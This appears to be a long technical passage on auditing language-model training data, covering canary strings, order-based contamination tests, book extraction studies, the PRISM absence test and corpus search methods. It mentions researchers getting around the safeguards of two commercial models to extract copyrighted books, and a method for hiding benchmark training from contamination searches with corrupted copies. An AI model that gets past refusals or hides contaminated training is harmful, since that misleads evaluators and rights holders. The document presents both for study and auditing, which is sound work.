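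Data-use auditing applies the same logic to ordinary prose. The owner prepares two versions of each document, publishes one at random, and keeps the other secret. If a model trained on neither version nor anything influenced by either, it will have lower loss on the published version about half the time. This is true even if one version is much better written, because each is equally likely to be published. Suppose an owner does this with 1,000 documents and a model has lower loss on the published version for 560 of them. The probability of getting 560 or more by chance is less than 1 in 10,000.

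### The order of a test set

The published order of a benchmark's questions can act as a canary even if nobody planted it as one. Ten questions can appear in about 3.6 million orders. If the makers shuffled them before release, a model that never trained on the file should favor the published order only by chance, but a model that trained on the whole file may have learned which question follows which.

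Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turn this into a test. The auditor joins the questions into one long text, measures its probability under the model, and repeats this with m random shuffles:

p = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the published order) / (m + 1)

Very small p-values would take a huge number of shuffles, so the paper also introduces a faster version. It splits the benchmark into blocks, compares how probable each block is in its published order with the average for its shuffles, and uses a t-test to check whether the published order is consistently more probable.

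A model with 1.4 billion parameters was trained on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets, each appearing between 1 and 100 times. The faster test missed all three sets that appeared once, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. For every set that appeared ten or more times, the p-value was below 1 in 10 billion. In another experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

The test requires token probabilities and a benchmark whose questions were equally likely to appear in any order. The developer must also have trained on the questions in their published order, because shuffling them individually destroys the evidence. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 parts of the benchmark MMLU because models that could not have trained on them seemed to assign the published order a higher probability than other orders. They urge benchmark makers to shuffle their questions and announce that they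 did.

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* tested four open models on eight public benchmarks and found little sign that the models had trained on them. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, which the paper considers borderline given how many tests it ran. From an experiment that planted test sets in a model's training data, the paper infers that the audited models probably had not seen most of the benchmarks more than 2 to 10 times. This is a rare case in which a negative result tells an auditor something, because the experiment had measured what the test can detect. But some of the audited models had trained on far more text than the experimental one, so they may remember the order of a file less well.

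*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a later study, used the same test and flagged multilingual benchmarks in nearly every open model tested. One of them, XQuAD, asks several questions about each paragraph. If the published file keeps those questions together, even a model that never saw it would assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffle that scatters them. The low p-values are therefore weaker evidence than they appear, unless the examples in each file were in random order.

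### Why a long passage is strong evidence

Even an owner who planted nothing in a text can prove that a model trained on it if the model reproduces a long enough passage. Each additional token makes a chance match less likely. Suppose a model that never trained on the passage had a 50 percent chance of guessing each next token correctly, which is generous for literary prose. Its chance of producing 50 correct tokens in a row would be about 1 in 10¹⁵. Even with a million prompts, the chance of a single success would be about 1 in a billion.

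Zhang and colleagues quantify this with a rough version of the canary bound. If P is the set of prompts the auditor tries and U is the set of plausible continuations, all about equally likely, then the false positive rate is at most about |P|/|U|. So it proves nothing if a model continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", because there is only one plausible continuation, or if it repeats a sentence from its prompt. The usual minimum for a convincing match is 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

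In practice, some continuations are likelier than others, so Cooper and colleagues measured how often models match text they never saw. They gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training corpus and 5,000 from entries dated after its cutoff. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54 percent of the training passages. The test's certified false positive rate was 1.84 percent, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization could have been ordinary prediction. The model reproduced the next 50 tokens for 0.74 percent of the training passages and for only one of the 5,000 newer ones, which turned out to contain text from the training corpus. Newer articles are poor controls for tests that rely on small differences in loss, but a difference of a year or two is unlikely to explain exact 50-token matches.

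### Whole books from open and commercial models

Researchers have since recovered far more than 50 tokens. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 17 models on 50 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. They had the weights, so they didn't need to generate text to calculate the probability that a model would continue a passage word for word. They multiplied the probabilities of the next 50 tokens and repeated this throughout each book. The table shows how much of two novels each model would reproduce with at least the stated probability.

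| Model | Book | At least 50% | At least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 43.26% | 90.89% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.12% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 4.40% | 25.48% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.10% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.08% | 0.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.26% | 0.34% |

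Llama 3.1 70B generated nearly the whole of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when given only the first line of the first chapter. But even the largest models had not memorized most of the books tested.

Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked how low a model's probability of generating a passage could be and still be evidence of training. They paired each of four books from Books3 with a newer book by the same author, published after Llama 3.1's cutoff, and used the probability of the newer book's most probable passage as the threshold. They first removed older text quoted in the newer books, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in a *Hunger Games* prequel. The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games*, but almost none of *Killer Instinct*, another of the four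 books.

Most of this evidence is available only to someone with the weights. If a model has a 10⁻²¹ probability of producing a passage, an outsider sending a thousand prompts a second would need about seven times the age of the universe to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it once. With up to 100,000 attempts per passage, an outsider could expect to recover only 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word.

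Some commercial models nevertheless reproduce books at length. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They supplied a few words from the start of a book and then repeatedly asked the model to continue. Their measure, near-verbatim recall, is the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in the right order, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. These are their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

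| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost of continuing the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures don't rank the models by how much they memorized. They had to get around the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, while the other two models complied with a plain request. Most of their attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less. But even GPT-4.1's 821 words, the lowest figure in the table, are far more than chance could explain, so they are convincing evidence that the model was trained on that passage.

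Very high recovery figures can mislead when they count short matches. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned three large models, gave them plot summaries of 81 books, and collected 100 attempts at each excerpt. It reported that models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of a book. Cooper (2026) objects in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this figure counts any five-word match, pooled over about 100 times as much generated text as the book contains. The summaries also supplied names, events and phrases from the books, so a model could produce five-word matches by following its instructions.

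Cooper notes that the study never ran the same procedure on books published after the models were trained, which would have shown how many matches to expect by chance. One of the study's results suggests that the number is high. After fine-tuning only on artificial stories, GPT-4o scored 19.4 percent on *The Handmaid's Tale*, although it produced no exact passage longer than 18 words. Cooper, who also worked on the other book studies described here, accepts the longest matches in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* as genuine extraction. One was about 460 words long, which is good evidence of training whatever the problems with the headline figure.

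### Text that the corpus did not contain

The main objection to extraction as proof comes from Liu and colleagues, who removed every exact copy of certain passages from the training data and retrained their models. The retrained models still completed about 40 percent of those passages. If a model can complete a passage that its corpus doesn't contain, then a completion doesn't seem to prove that the passage was in the training data.

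When the researchers looked for an explanation, they found near-duplicates in the data for every passage they checked, but the search was so resource-intensive that they checked only a few. Their strictest filter deleted any stretch of the data that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage. The few completions that remained after this filtering were mostly predictable patterns. The researchers found no case of a model producing a long, distinctive passage without similar text in the corpus. Their main experiment also counted completions of 25 tokens, half the usual minimum.

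*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-match experiment with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and 1,000 memorized passages. Many of the memorized passages were software licenses and other standard text. Such text exists online in many slightly different versions, so deleting one exact wording leaves close copies behind.

Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit this weakness. They took recent texts of about 250 tokens, including a news article and a blog post, and made up to 2,000 corrupted copies of each, for example by replacing tokens at random or changing the case of letters. After a little fine-tuning on these copies, models could reproduce the originals, even though the copies shared no long run of tokens with them. Even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, reproduced one text when about half of the tokens in the copies were random. A dishonest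 developer could use the same method to train on a benchmark without its questions turning up in a search of the training data.

These results show that a model can reproduce a string that its corpus didn't contain exactly. They are still consistent with the claim that the corpus contained the passage or something made from its wording, since the near-duplicates and the corrupted copies both came from the text. Cooper and colleagues similarly argue that Liu and colleagues treated passages as absent when close copies remained in the data.

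Even this narrower claim doesn't show where the developer got the text. A page of a novel could have come from a licensed copy, a pirated library, a fan's website or the output of another model. It also doesn't prove that the rest of the book was in the training data. Ahmed and colleagues claim only that the recovered passages were in the training data, though they go further for four books that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost in full. An auditor must also check that the model isn't copying from a search result or an attached file.

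Canaries can sometimes also identify which copy of a dataset the training text came from. A publisher that licenses its archive to ten companies could put a different random string in each company's copy. If a model's outputs show that it was trained on the third company's string, its developer used text from that company's copy, though someone else may have leaked it first.

### Why these methods settle few disputes

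Most disputed data has no canary because its owner released it before anyone thought to plant one. A novelist can add a random string to a new edition, but not to the copies already in circulation. Order tests apply only to datasets that come in a fixed, arbitrary order, so they don't work for a novel, whose chapters have only one sensible order.

Extraction needs no preparation, but it works only for text that a model has memorized, and models don't memorize most text well enough to extract. The books that models reproduce at length tend to be famous ones with many copies online. An unpublished engineering report that appeared once in a corpus is much less likely to be extractable, although its owner may have more reason to worry.

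Commercial products also block long quotations. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty reply with a link to a page about its safeguards against reciting copyrighted text. A refusal is weak evidence about whether the model memorized the next page. Ahmed and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later complied with the same one.

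### When nothing comes out

A failed extraction is therefore very weak evidence that a developer left a text out of training. In the Wikipedia experiment, OLMo 2 32B reproduced less than 1 percent of the passages known to be in its corpus. If an auditor initially put the probability that a passage was in the corpus at 50 percent, a failure would lower it to about 49.8 percent. A success would raise it to about 95 percent, even counting the one contaminated control as a false alarm.

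A model's failure to reproduce a book does not prove that the book was left out of its training data. Meta has said that it trained the first Llama models on Books3, which includes *Sandman Slim*, yet only 0.27 percent of that novel has at least a 1 percent chance of being reproduced by Llama 1 65B. Pythia 12B was trained on a corpus that contained *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, for which the figure is 0.40 percent.

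The novel *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, which Ahmed and colleagues included in their experiment, was almost certainly absent from the training data of all four commercial models because it came out in July 2025, after their training cutoffs. None of the models could continue its opening. They also failed to continue the opening of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance that has been in Books3 since 2020 and may well have been in their training data. Since the result was the same for both books, only the publication date gives a reason to believe that the first was absent.

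## Testing a model's behaviour for signs that it was not trained on a dataset

When a dataset is older than the model, dates can't show that it was left out of training. An auditor could instead use a test that detects training data reliably enough for a negative result to be evidence of absence, or look for behaviour typical of models that never saw the data.

### How much a miss is worth

If a weak test fails to detect a dataset, that barely changes the odds that the model was trained on it. Banaei and colleagues measured how quickly a test improves when documents are repeated by inserting some scientific papers into the training data several times and comparing the result with their twin model. The last column assumes the auditor began with even odds.

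| Copies of the paper in training | Papers caught at a 1% false positive rate | Probability of inclusion after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 49% |
| 2 | 14% | 46% |
| 4 | 41% | 37% |
| 8 | 79% | 18% |

The figures for repeated papers come from only about 100 pairs at each level, and no outsider would have the twin.

A negative result can be much stronger evidence of absence when the auditor pools documents. The same experiment implies that a test with 30 matched pairs and the twin would detect training on the whole collection about 99 percent of the time, at the 5 percent significance level. Finding nothing would lower the probability of inclusion from 50 percent to just over 1 percent. However, the test requires closely matched documents that were certainly not used in training. When Banaei and colleagues used Stack Exchange posts as controls for 13 scientific papers that they had never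 inserted into the training data, the test wrongly flagged the papers in more than 99.9 percent of trials. A mismatch in the other direction could cause the test to miss real training.

The calculation also assumes that the developer used every document. If the developer used one in ten, the average effect would be a tenth as large, and the auditor would need about 100 times as many pairs.

In laboratory work, a test's detection limit is the smallest amount it can reliably find. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren et al., 2026) applies the idea to the privacy tests that companies might run before releasing a model as anonymous under draft European guidelines. In its example, a test is run on 1,000 records and wrongly flags one in a thousand. One false flag is normal, so only four or more flags count as a finding. Four records that left a trace are enough if the test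 catches all of them, but if it catches only one in ten, there have to be 67 before it will reliably find anything. By the same arithmetic, an auditor who ran the weaker test on 1,000 documents and found nothing could not rule out that the developer had trained on several dozen of them.

To work out the detection limit, the auditor has to know how often the test catches records that were in the training data. Brännvall and colleagues suggest measuring this by planting records in the training run. If the test misses the planted records, its failure to find others is weak evidence that they were absent. Planting requires the developer's cooperation, and the planted records may be easier to detect than those in the dataset being audited.

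In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained 502 small models, leaving out one example at a time. Although the researchers knew which example was missing from each model's training data, tests of the models' outputs often failed to detect it. For 7.8 percent of the examples, the omission became detectable only when the researchers examined more of the models' internal activations.

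### Comparing a model with one that never saw the data

An auditor could also test whether a model behaves like one that never trained on the dataset. Researchers make this comparison when they study unlearning, the removal of chosen data's influence from a trained model. TOFU, an unlearning benchmark, counts the data as forgotten if a statistical test cannot distinguish the model from one that never trained on them, with p above 0.05. But *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) points out that the score depends on the test's power. Every method it compared scored worse when the set of data to forget grew fivefold, so a model might pass only because the test used too little data.

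A very sensitive test can detect differences between models that the dataset did not cause. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) compared models that had all been retrained from scratch without the data in question. The test could still tell them apart when they were trained with different batch sizes and numbers of steps. Any two separately trained models will differ somehow, so the auditor has to find out whether the dataset explains the difference.

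### How PRISM works

PRISM, which Shetty and colleagues at JPMorgan AI Research presented in March 2026, compares the audited model with two others by how documents rank in difficulty for each model. The same documents tend to be hard to predict for two models that never trained on them. Training on the documents makes the hard ones easier and changes the ranking.

To demonstrate this, Shetty and colleagues trained Pythia-410m on 6 billion more tokens, which included several new datasets. They compared its rankings with those of Pythia-1b, a larger model that had not seen the new datasets. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. After the extra training, the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.25 for Wikipedia text and from 0.82 to 0.45 for scientific papers.

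An auditor who wants to know whether a target model T trained on a dataset follows these steps:

1. Choose a reference model R that certainly did not train on the dataset.
2. Make an exposed copy, E, by training R on the dataset while also training it to imitate T's token probabilities. E is a stand-in for what T would be like if it had trained on the dataset.
3. Score each document's difficulty under all three models.
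4. Rank the documents by score and calculate how well T's ranking agrees with R's and with E's.

The difficulty score is Min-K%++, a relative of the Min-K% test. For each token, it calculates

z = (log p − μ) / σ

where p is the probability the model gave to the actual token, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probabilities that the model expected at that position. The document's score is the average z of its least probable tokens. Shetty and colleagues chose this score because training changed its rankings more consistently than those of other scores they tried.

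In step 2, the training minimizes

(1 − λ) × loss on the text + λτ² × difference from T's probabilities

with λ = 0.7 and τ = 2. A higher λ puts more weight on imitation, and τ smooths the probabilities before the comparison.

The test statistic is the difference between the two correlations:

Δ = ρ(R, T) − ρ(E, T)

The null hypothesis is Δ ≤ 0, meaning that the target agrees with the exposed copy at least as well as with the clean reference. The alternative, Δ > 0, counts as evidence that the target did not train on the dataset. To calculate a p-value, the auditor uses a bootstrap, which draws documents from the dataset at random, with replacement, to make 10,000 new samples of the same size:

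p = (1 + number of samples with Δ ≤ 0) / 10,001

For a set of medical abstracts, the original Pythia-410m had correlations of 0.84 with the reference and 0.42 with the exposed copy, giving a Δ of about 0.42 and a p-value of 0.0001. The version trained on the abstracts had correlations of 0.33 and 0.59, giving a Δ of −0.26 and a p-value of 1. PRISM therefore indicated that the original model had not trained on the abstracts, but did not indicate this for the version that had.

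### What the experiments found

Shetty and colleagues tested PRISM on eight datasets, including court documents, Enron emails and Reddit posts, with 359 to 990 short documents in each. PRISM cleared all four Pythia models that had not trained on any of the datasets, which had 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with p-values of 0.0002 or less on every dataset. It never cleared the version of Pythia-410m that had trained on all eight, for which the lowest p-value was 0.11. In a further experiment, the results were stable until the sample fell below about 150 documents.

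Using rankings seems to matter. When the researchers instead compared the target's raw scores with those of the exposed copy, the test wrongly cleared the trained model on all eight datasets.

PRISM never cleared a model that had trained on the data, which is the most important result for an auditor, but all eight results come from one trained model. Even if they were independent, a test that wrongly clears 31 percent of such cases would have a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes in eight attempts. Starting from even odds, clearance would lower the probability of inclusion to about 5 percent if the test wrongly cleared 5 percent of such cases, but only to 24 percent if it wrongly cleared 31 percent. No independent replication appears to have been published by December 2026.

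Shetty and colleagues also used that one trained model to choose λ. On Wikipedia text, they picked the lowest value that seemed safe from wrongly clearing the model, then used that value for the other datasets. An auditor testing an unfamiliar model has no version of it known to have been trained on the dataset, so they can't use one to check whether λ is high enough.

The fall in correlation from 0.84 to 0.25 may not be entirely due to the Wikipedia text, since the 6 billion tokens of extra training also changed the model in other ways. The researchers had held back part of each of the eight datasets from that training, and PRISM should have cleared the model on all eight held-back parts. It cleared the model on seven, though three of the p-values were between 0.01 and 0.03, and failed to clear it on the medical abstracts, where the p-value was 0.84. Training on other text can therefore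 make an unseen dataset look more like a seen one.

### The null hypothesis is not training itself

Rejecting PRISM's null hypothesis shows that the target's ranking agrees better with the reference's than with the exposed copy's. To conclude that the target did not train on the dataset, an auditor must also assume that Δ would be zero or less if the target had trained on it. The experiments give reason to doubt this assumption, because Δ for the trained model was above zero on five of the eight datasets, although not by enough to be statistically significant.

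On the scientific papers, for example, Δ was 0.054 with 500 documents. If Δ stayed the same with 1,000 documents, the p-value would fall below 0.05 and PRISM would wrongly clear the model. Adding data, which usually makes a test safer, could therefore turn a slight bias toward absence into a statistically significant false result.

The choice of reference matters even more. These are the p-values for the model that had trained on the data, so any value below 0.05 is a false clearance:

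| Reference model | Medical abstracts | Hacker News | Scientific papers | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.858 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.461 | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.0004 |
| Pythia-1b | 1.000 | 0.354 | 0.113 | 0.302 |

The two smaller references wrongly cleared the trained model in six of eight cases. They correctly cleared the original model in seven of eight, so clearance with these references would lower a 50 percent probability of inclusion only to 46 percent. Shetty and colleagues conclude that the reference needs enough capacity, but most auditors of a leading commercial model would have to use a much smaller reference. PRISM correctly cleared Pythia-6.9b with a reference about a seventeenth its size, but nobody checked whether it would also have cleared a version of Pythia-6.9b that had been trained on the data.

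### Light exposure and partial inclusion

Faint traces are a bigger problem for PRISM than for a test of presence. If a test of presence misses a faint trace, the result is inconclusive, but PRISM may report evidence that the model never saw the dataset, because a lightly exposed model ranks documents much as an unexposed one does.

The exposed copy is trained on the dataset alone, just before the comparison, while a real developer might mix the same documents into trillions of tokens and continue training long afterward. Banaei and colleagues found that much of the effect of early documents fades by the end of a training stage. A target that saw the dataset once, early on, could therefore resemble the clean reference more than the exposed copy. Shetty and colleagues acknowledge that longer training runs might change their results.

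PRISM also assumes that the developer used either the whole dataset or none of it. Suppose the developer used 5 of 500 documents. Even if training moved all five from one end of the ranking to the other, a perfect correlation of 1 would fall only to about 0.94. In the experiments, the typical Δ for an unexposed model was several times larger than that change, so PRISM would probably classify the target as unexposed. At best, PRISM can show that a developer did not use most of a dataset, which is weaker than showing that it used none.

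*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) describes a method that scores each passage of a document separately, then combines the scores so that a few strong signals are not lost in an average. The method can also list documents suspected of being in the training data while limiting the expected share of false positives among them. But its null hypothesis is that each document was absent from training, so leaving a document off the list does not show that the model never saw it.

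### Finding a reference and getting the probabilities

PRISM still depends on dates when the auditor chooses the reference by its training cutoff, but it lets auditors use dates for more datasets. An article from 2023 is too old for its date to clear a model trained in 2025, but it is newer than the Pythia models' training data, so a Pythia model could be the reference. For a novel from 1997, the auditor would need a reference with a published training corpus and would have to search that corpus for the novel. If the reference had been trained on the dataset, the target might agree with it because both were trained on the same text, and PRISM could wrongly clear the target. An older reference is less likely to have this problem, but it is usually less capable, which may also increase the risk of false clearance.

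Another possible sign of absence requires no reference model. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025), which introduced the CoDeC test, reports that putting examples from an unseen dataset in the prompt usually raises a model's confidence about other items from that dataset, while examples from a memorized dataset tend to lower it. A rise in confidence could therefore be evidence that a model did not train on the dataset, but an auditor would have to know how often the same rise occurs in models that trained on the data without memorizing it.

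Few outsiders could run PRISM on a closed model, because calculating μ and σ requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, and so does the imitation step. Shetty and colleagues say that some commercial services provide the necessary access, but the service described in OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) returned probabilities only for the tokens the model generated and up to five alternatives at each position. OpenAI's newer reasoning models don't return even those. The imitation step is also harder if the target and the reference divide text into different tokens, a problem that Shetty and colleagues avoided by using models with the same or similar tokenizers. For now, PRISM is practical mainly for open-weight models and for developers testing their own. A developer with complete records could search the training corpus instead.

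## What a developer's internal audit can and cannot establish

A developer with a good training record can check whether a dataset was in the corpus instead of inferring it from the model's behavior. With the record, inclusion is easier to prove than exclusion, which is the reverse of what happens when auditors rely on behavior. One matching file in a batch the model trained on proves inclusion, but proving exclusion requires a complete record and a search that would have found the data in any form that counts as a copy.

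Suppose the firm that owns the 400-page engineering report asks a model's developer to check whether the model was trained on it. The auditor first needs a list of places to search.

### From a list of sources to the batches

The auditor traces the released weights back through every model they were built on and lists the data sources used at each stage of training. The list has to include large sources, such as web crawls and licensed archives, and small ones that are easy to forget, such as demonstration answers that contractors wrote or documents that AI agents opened while practicing tasks. If the developer started from another company's open weights, part of the list will be missing, and the auditor cannot recover it from the developer's own systems.

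The auditor then traces which of those files the model trained on. A data loader reads the files, cuts them into sequences of tokens and passes the sequences to training in batches. Some loaders log which file each sequence came from. Without such a log, the auditor can often rerun the loader with the same code, settings and random seed to reproduce the batches in order. The Pythia models come with tools that let anyone do this.

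The planned batches may also differ from the ones that shaped the weights. When the loss jumped during the training of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, the team went back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches. The model had already trained on some of those batches, but restoring the checkpoint undid their updates. A file that appeared only in the undone batches would be in the loader's plan and its log but would have had no effect on the released weights. The auditor therefore also needs the log of restarts.

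If a page of the report appears in a batch that did contribute to the weights, the only remaining risk is a mistaken match. For example, an engineering report may quote two pages of a national safety code, and a match on those pages would show only that the model trained on the code. The auditor should check that the matched wording originated in the report.

### Searching for exact copies

The best public examples of corpus search come from fully open models. Nik Khah's counts came from infini-gram, a search tool built on a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All the occurrences of "the bridge failed" are next to each other in the list, so the program only has to find the first and the last. Each step of the search halves the remaining list, so finding either end takes about 42 steps, even with four trillion positions.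 Queries took about 30 milliseconds each. At that rate, an auditor could check 5,000 sentences from the report in two and a half minutes.

The length of the search string can change how many matches an audit finds. Nik Khah extended twelve passages from novels word by word, from 6 words to 40, and counted the matches at each length. Most kept the same count throughout. In a few, the count fell by a factor of about ten past 25 words, where copies of the book began to differ in formatting, and one fell to zero by the tenth word. An auditor should therefore search for many short sentences rather than a few long passages. Nik Khah settled on 10 to 16 words, which is usually long enough to identify a book and short enough to still match after reformatting.

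A search can also miss a whole stage of training. The OLMo-2 models finish pretraining on a separate mix of data that the index does not cover, so an empty result does not show that a text was absent from that mix. *OLMoTrace* (2025), a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, covers the later stages too. It finds stretches of a model's answer that occur word for word in the training data and displays the documents that contain them. For one of the institute's models, it searches about 4.6 trillion tokens of pretraining, mid-training and post-training data in a few seconds. This would help an auditor who has a suspicious answer but no copy of the text it might have come from.

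### Altered copies and paraphrases

To find near-duplicates, software commonly breaks each text into overlapping runs of five words and measures how many runs two texts share:

J = runs found in both texts / distinct runs found in either

Comparing every pair of texts this way would take far too long, so the software first computes a set of short fingerprints for each text, a technique called MinHash. For any one fingerprint, the chance that two texts agree is J. In a typical setup with 100 fingerprints in 20 groups of five, the software compares two texts only if they agree on all five fingerprints in at least one group. The chance of this is

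P(compared) = 1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰

A passage of 100 words contains 96 runs of five words. If someone changes five words, spaced well apart, each change alters five runs. The two versions then share 71 of 121 distinct runs, so J is 0.59 and the software has a 76 percent chance of comparing them. With ten changed words, J is 0.32 and the chance is only 6 percent. An auditor can tune the groups to catch looser copies, but this produces many more false candidates. Either way, the auditor has to state how much alteration the search allows for.

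Searching whole documents for near-duplicates can also miss a quotation. If a website reproduces one 300-word page of the report inside a 10,000-word article, the article and the page share at most about 3 percent of their word sequences, so the software would almost never compare them. Many developers run this search to remove duplicates before training, but an auditor can't reuse the results as evidence that the report was absent. The auditor has to split the corpus into passages before searching it.

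To find paraphrases, a developer has to compare meanings. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded benchmark questions that scored about as well as GPT-4 on those benchmarks. Searches for shared strings missed the reworded questions. The researchers did better by converting every text to a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, retrieving the nearest texts, and asking a strong language model whether each pair was the same question. They found 8 to 18 percent of HumanEval, a coding benchmark, in two public training datasets this way. The method works for benchmark questions because two questions are the same if they pose the same problem. The overlap between a report on a bridge failure and a newspaper article about the failure is much less clearly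 defined.

If the developer produced the rewrites itself, an auditor who has the documents fed into the rewriting program can run an ordinary string search on them for the report's original wording. This will find a page even if its rewritten version no longer matches. Developers who want to prove exclusion later should therefore keep the inputs as carefully as the outputs.

### Planting items to test the search

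An empty search result is weak evidence that a text is absent until the auditor knows that the search was working. Nik Khah notes that an index also returns nothing when it is offline, overloaded or given a malformed query, and that this looks the same as a count of zero. He started every batch of queries with the words "It is a truth universally acknowledged", which he knew to be in the corpus, and discarded the batch if the count was zero. He also changed a word or two in each of twelve famous lines to make sentences he expected to be absent, but the search found two of them in the corpus because people had written them.

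Finding a famous sentence shows only that the index is running. To measure how much the search misses, the auditor can plant test documents in copies of the source data before anyone filters or indexes those copies, then count how many the search finds. Brännvall and colleagues suggest planting records in a training run, but their method tests the model rather than the search. The test documents should resemble the forms in which the report might appear, including scanned pages with transcription errors, text pasted into an email and a version with the tables removed. Someone other than the person running the search should choose them.

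If the search recovers all 100 planted documents, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3 percent, because a search with that miss rate would recover all 100 about 5 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). The result also applies only to the kinds of copy and the sources that the auditor tested, so a perfect score on planted web pages doesn't show whether the search would find copies in a folder of fine-tuning data on another team's server.

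### Chats, purchases and access logs

Some data can reach training by routes that a list of datasets doesn't show. If the firm's engineers discussed the report with the developer's chatbot, the auditor has to find out whether those conversations could enter training. That depends on the user's setting when the developer exported each conversation, which may differ from the setting today. The auditor has to check everyone who had the file. If eight engineers used the chatbot and seven refused to let their conversations be used for training, the eighth could still have supplied the whole report, as could a consultant the firm had forgotten about.

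The auditor also has to search the delivered files of any purchased collection, even if the seller promises that it has the rights to everything in it, because that promise doesn't establish what the collection contains. The auditor can search text generated by another company's model in the same way, but usually can't search the corpus that model was trained on.

Access logs can provide evidence of both inclusion and exclusion. An entry showing that a training job read a file is strong evidence that the file was at least a candidate for training. If a file was in a storage area that no training job ever opened, that is good evidence that this copy was excluded, and the auditor doesn't have to search the text. But employees copy files, and the log entries for the original don't show whether a training job read a copy under a new name.

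A developer may reasonably delete chats after a fixed period to protect users, or delete an archive when its license ends, but an auditor can't then search the deleted text. Keeping a hash of each deleted file would let the auditor recognize an identical copy, though not an altered one.

### Why a thorough search is not enough

The numbers show why completeness matters more than the quality of the search. Suppose the dataset has 100 documents, all of them were in the corpus, and the search finds each one with probability 0.9. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all 100 is

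0.1¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰

which is zero for any practical purpose. Now suppose there is a 3 percent chance that the whole dataset came in through a source that nobody indexed, such as a contractor's upload in the last week of fine-tuning. The search can't find anything there, so

P(nothing found | included) = 0.03 + 0.97 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3%

The same 3 percent would remain even if the search of the indexed data were flawless or the dataset contained a million documents. The search misses every document in an unindexed source, however many there are.

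A clean result of this quality is still far better evidence of absence than most tests on a model's outputs. If the auditor starts at even odds, a clean result lowers the probability of inclusion to about 3 percent, while a miss on a weak membership test lowers it only to 49 percent. If the auditor had good reason to start at 90 percent, a clean result would leave it at 21 percent. Partial use also weakens the result. If the developer used only one of the 100 documents, the chance of finding nothing rises to 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.1, or about 13 percent.

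The 3 percent is only an illustration, and no search can measure the real figure. But the auditor can check the record by picking sequences at random from the batches that the model trained on and looking for each one in the index. If all 300 sequences in a sample are there, the index probably covers at least 99 percent of the training data. The auditor should repeat this for each training stage, because a sample of the whole corpus would almost certainly miss a small fine-tuning set.

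Comparing token counts can also reveal a missing source as large as a crawl, but it won't reveal a single missing document unless the count is exact. The number of training steps and the batch size determine how many tokens a model trained on, and the listed files should account for all of them. The report is perhaps 200,000 tokens long, so in a 15.1-trillion-token pretraining run like that of K2-Horizon, a discrepancy of only 0.1 percent would leave room for about 75,000 such reports.

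If the auditor finds the report in a consumed batch, the finding holds whether the index covers 99 percent of the corpus or 5 percent. But the developer, who can search the corpus, usually wants to prove exclusion, and for that the index's coverage does matter. How an outsider could check any of this without taking the developer's word is a separate problem.

### Influence without a copy

A clean audit can rule out copies and near-duplicates to a stated standard, but information from the report could still have reached the model. The corpus may contain an article or lecture that explains why the bridge failed, and a model trained on it could reproduce the report's main conclusion. The report would still count as excluded, because a paraphrase doesn't count as a copy, though this might not reassure the firm.

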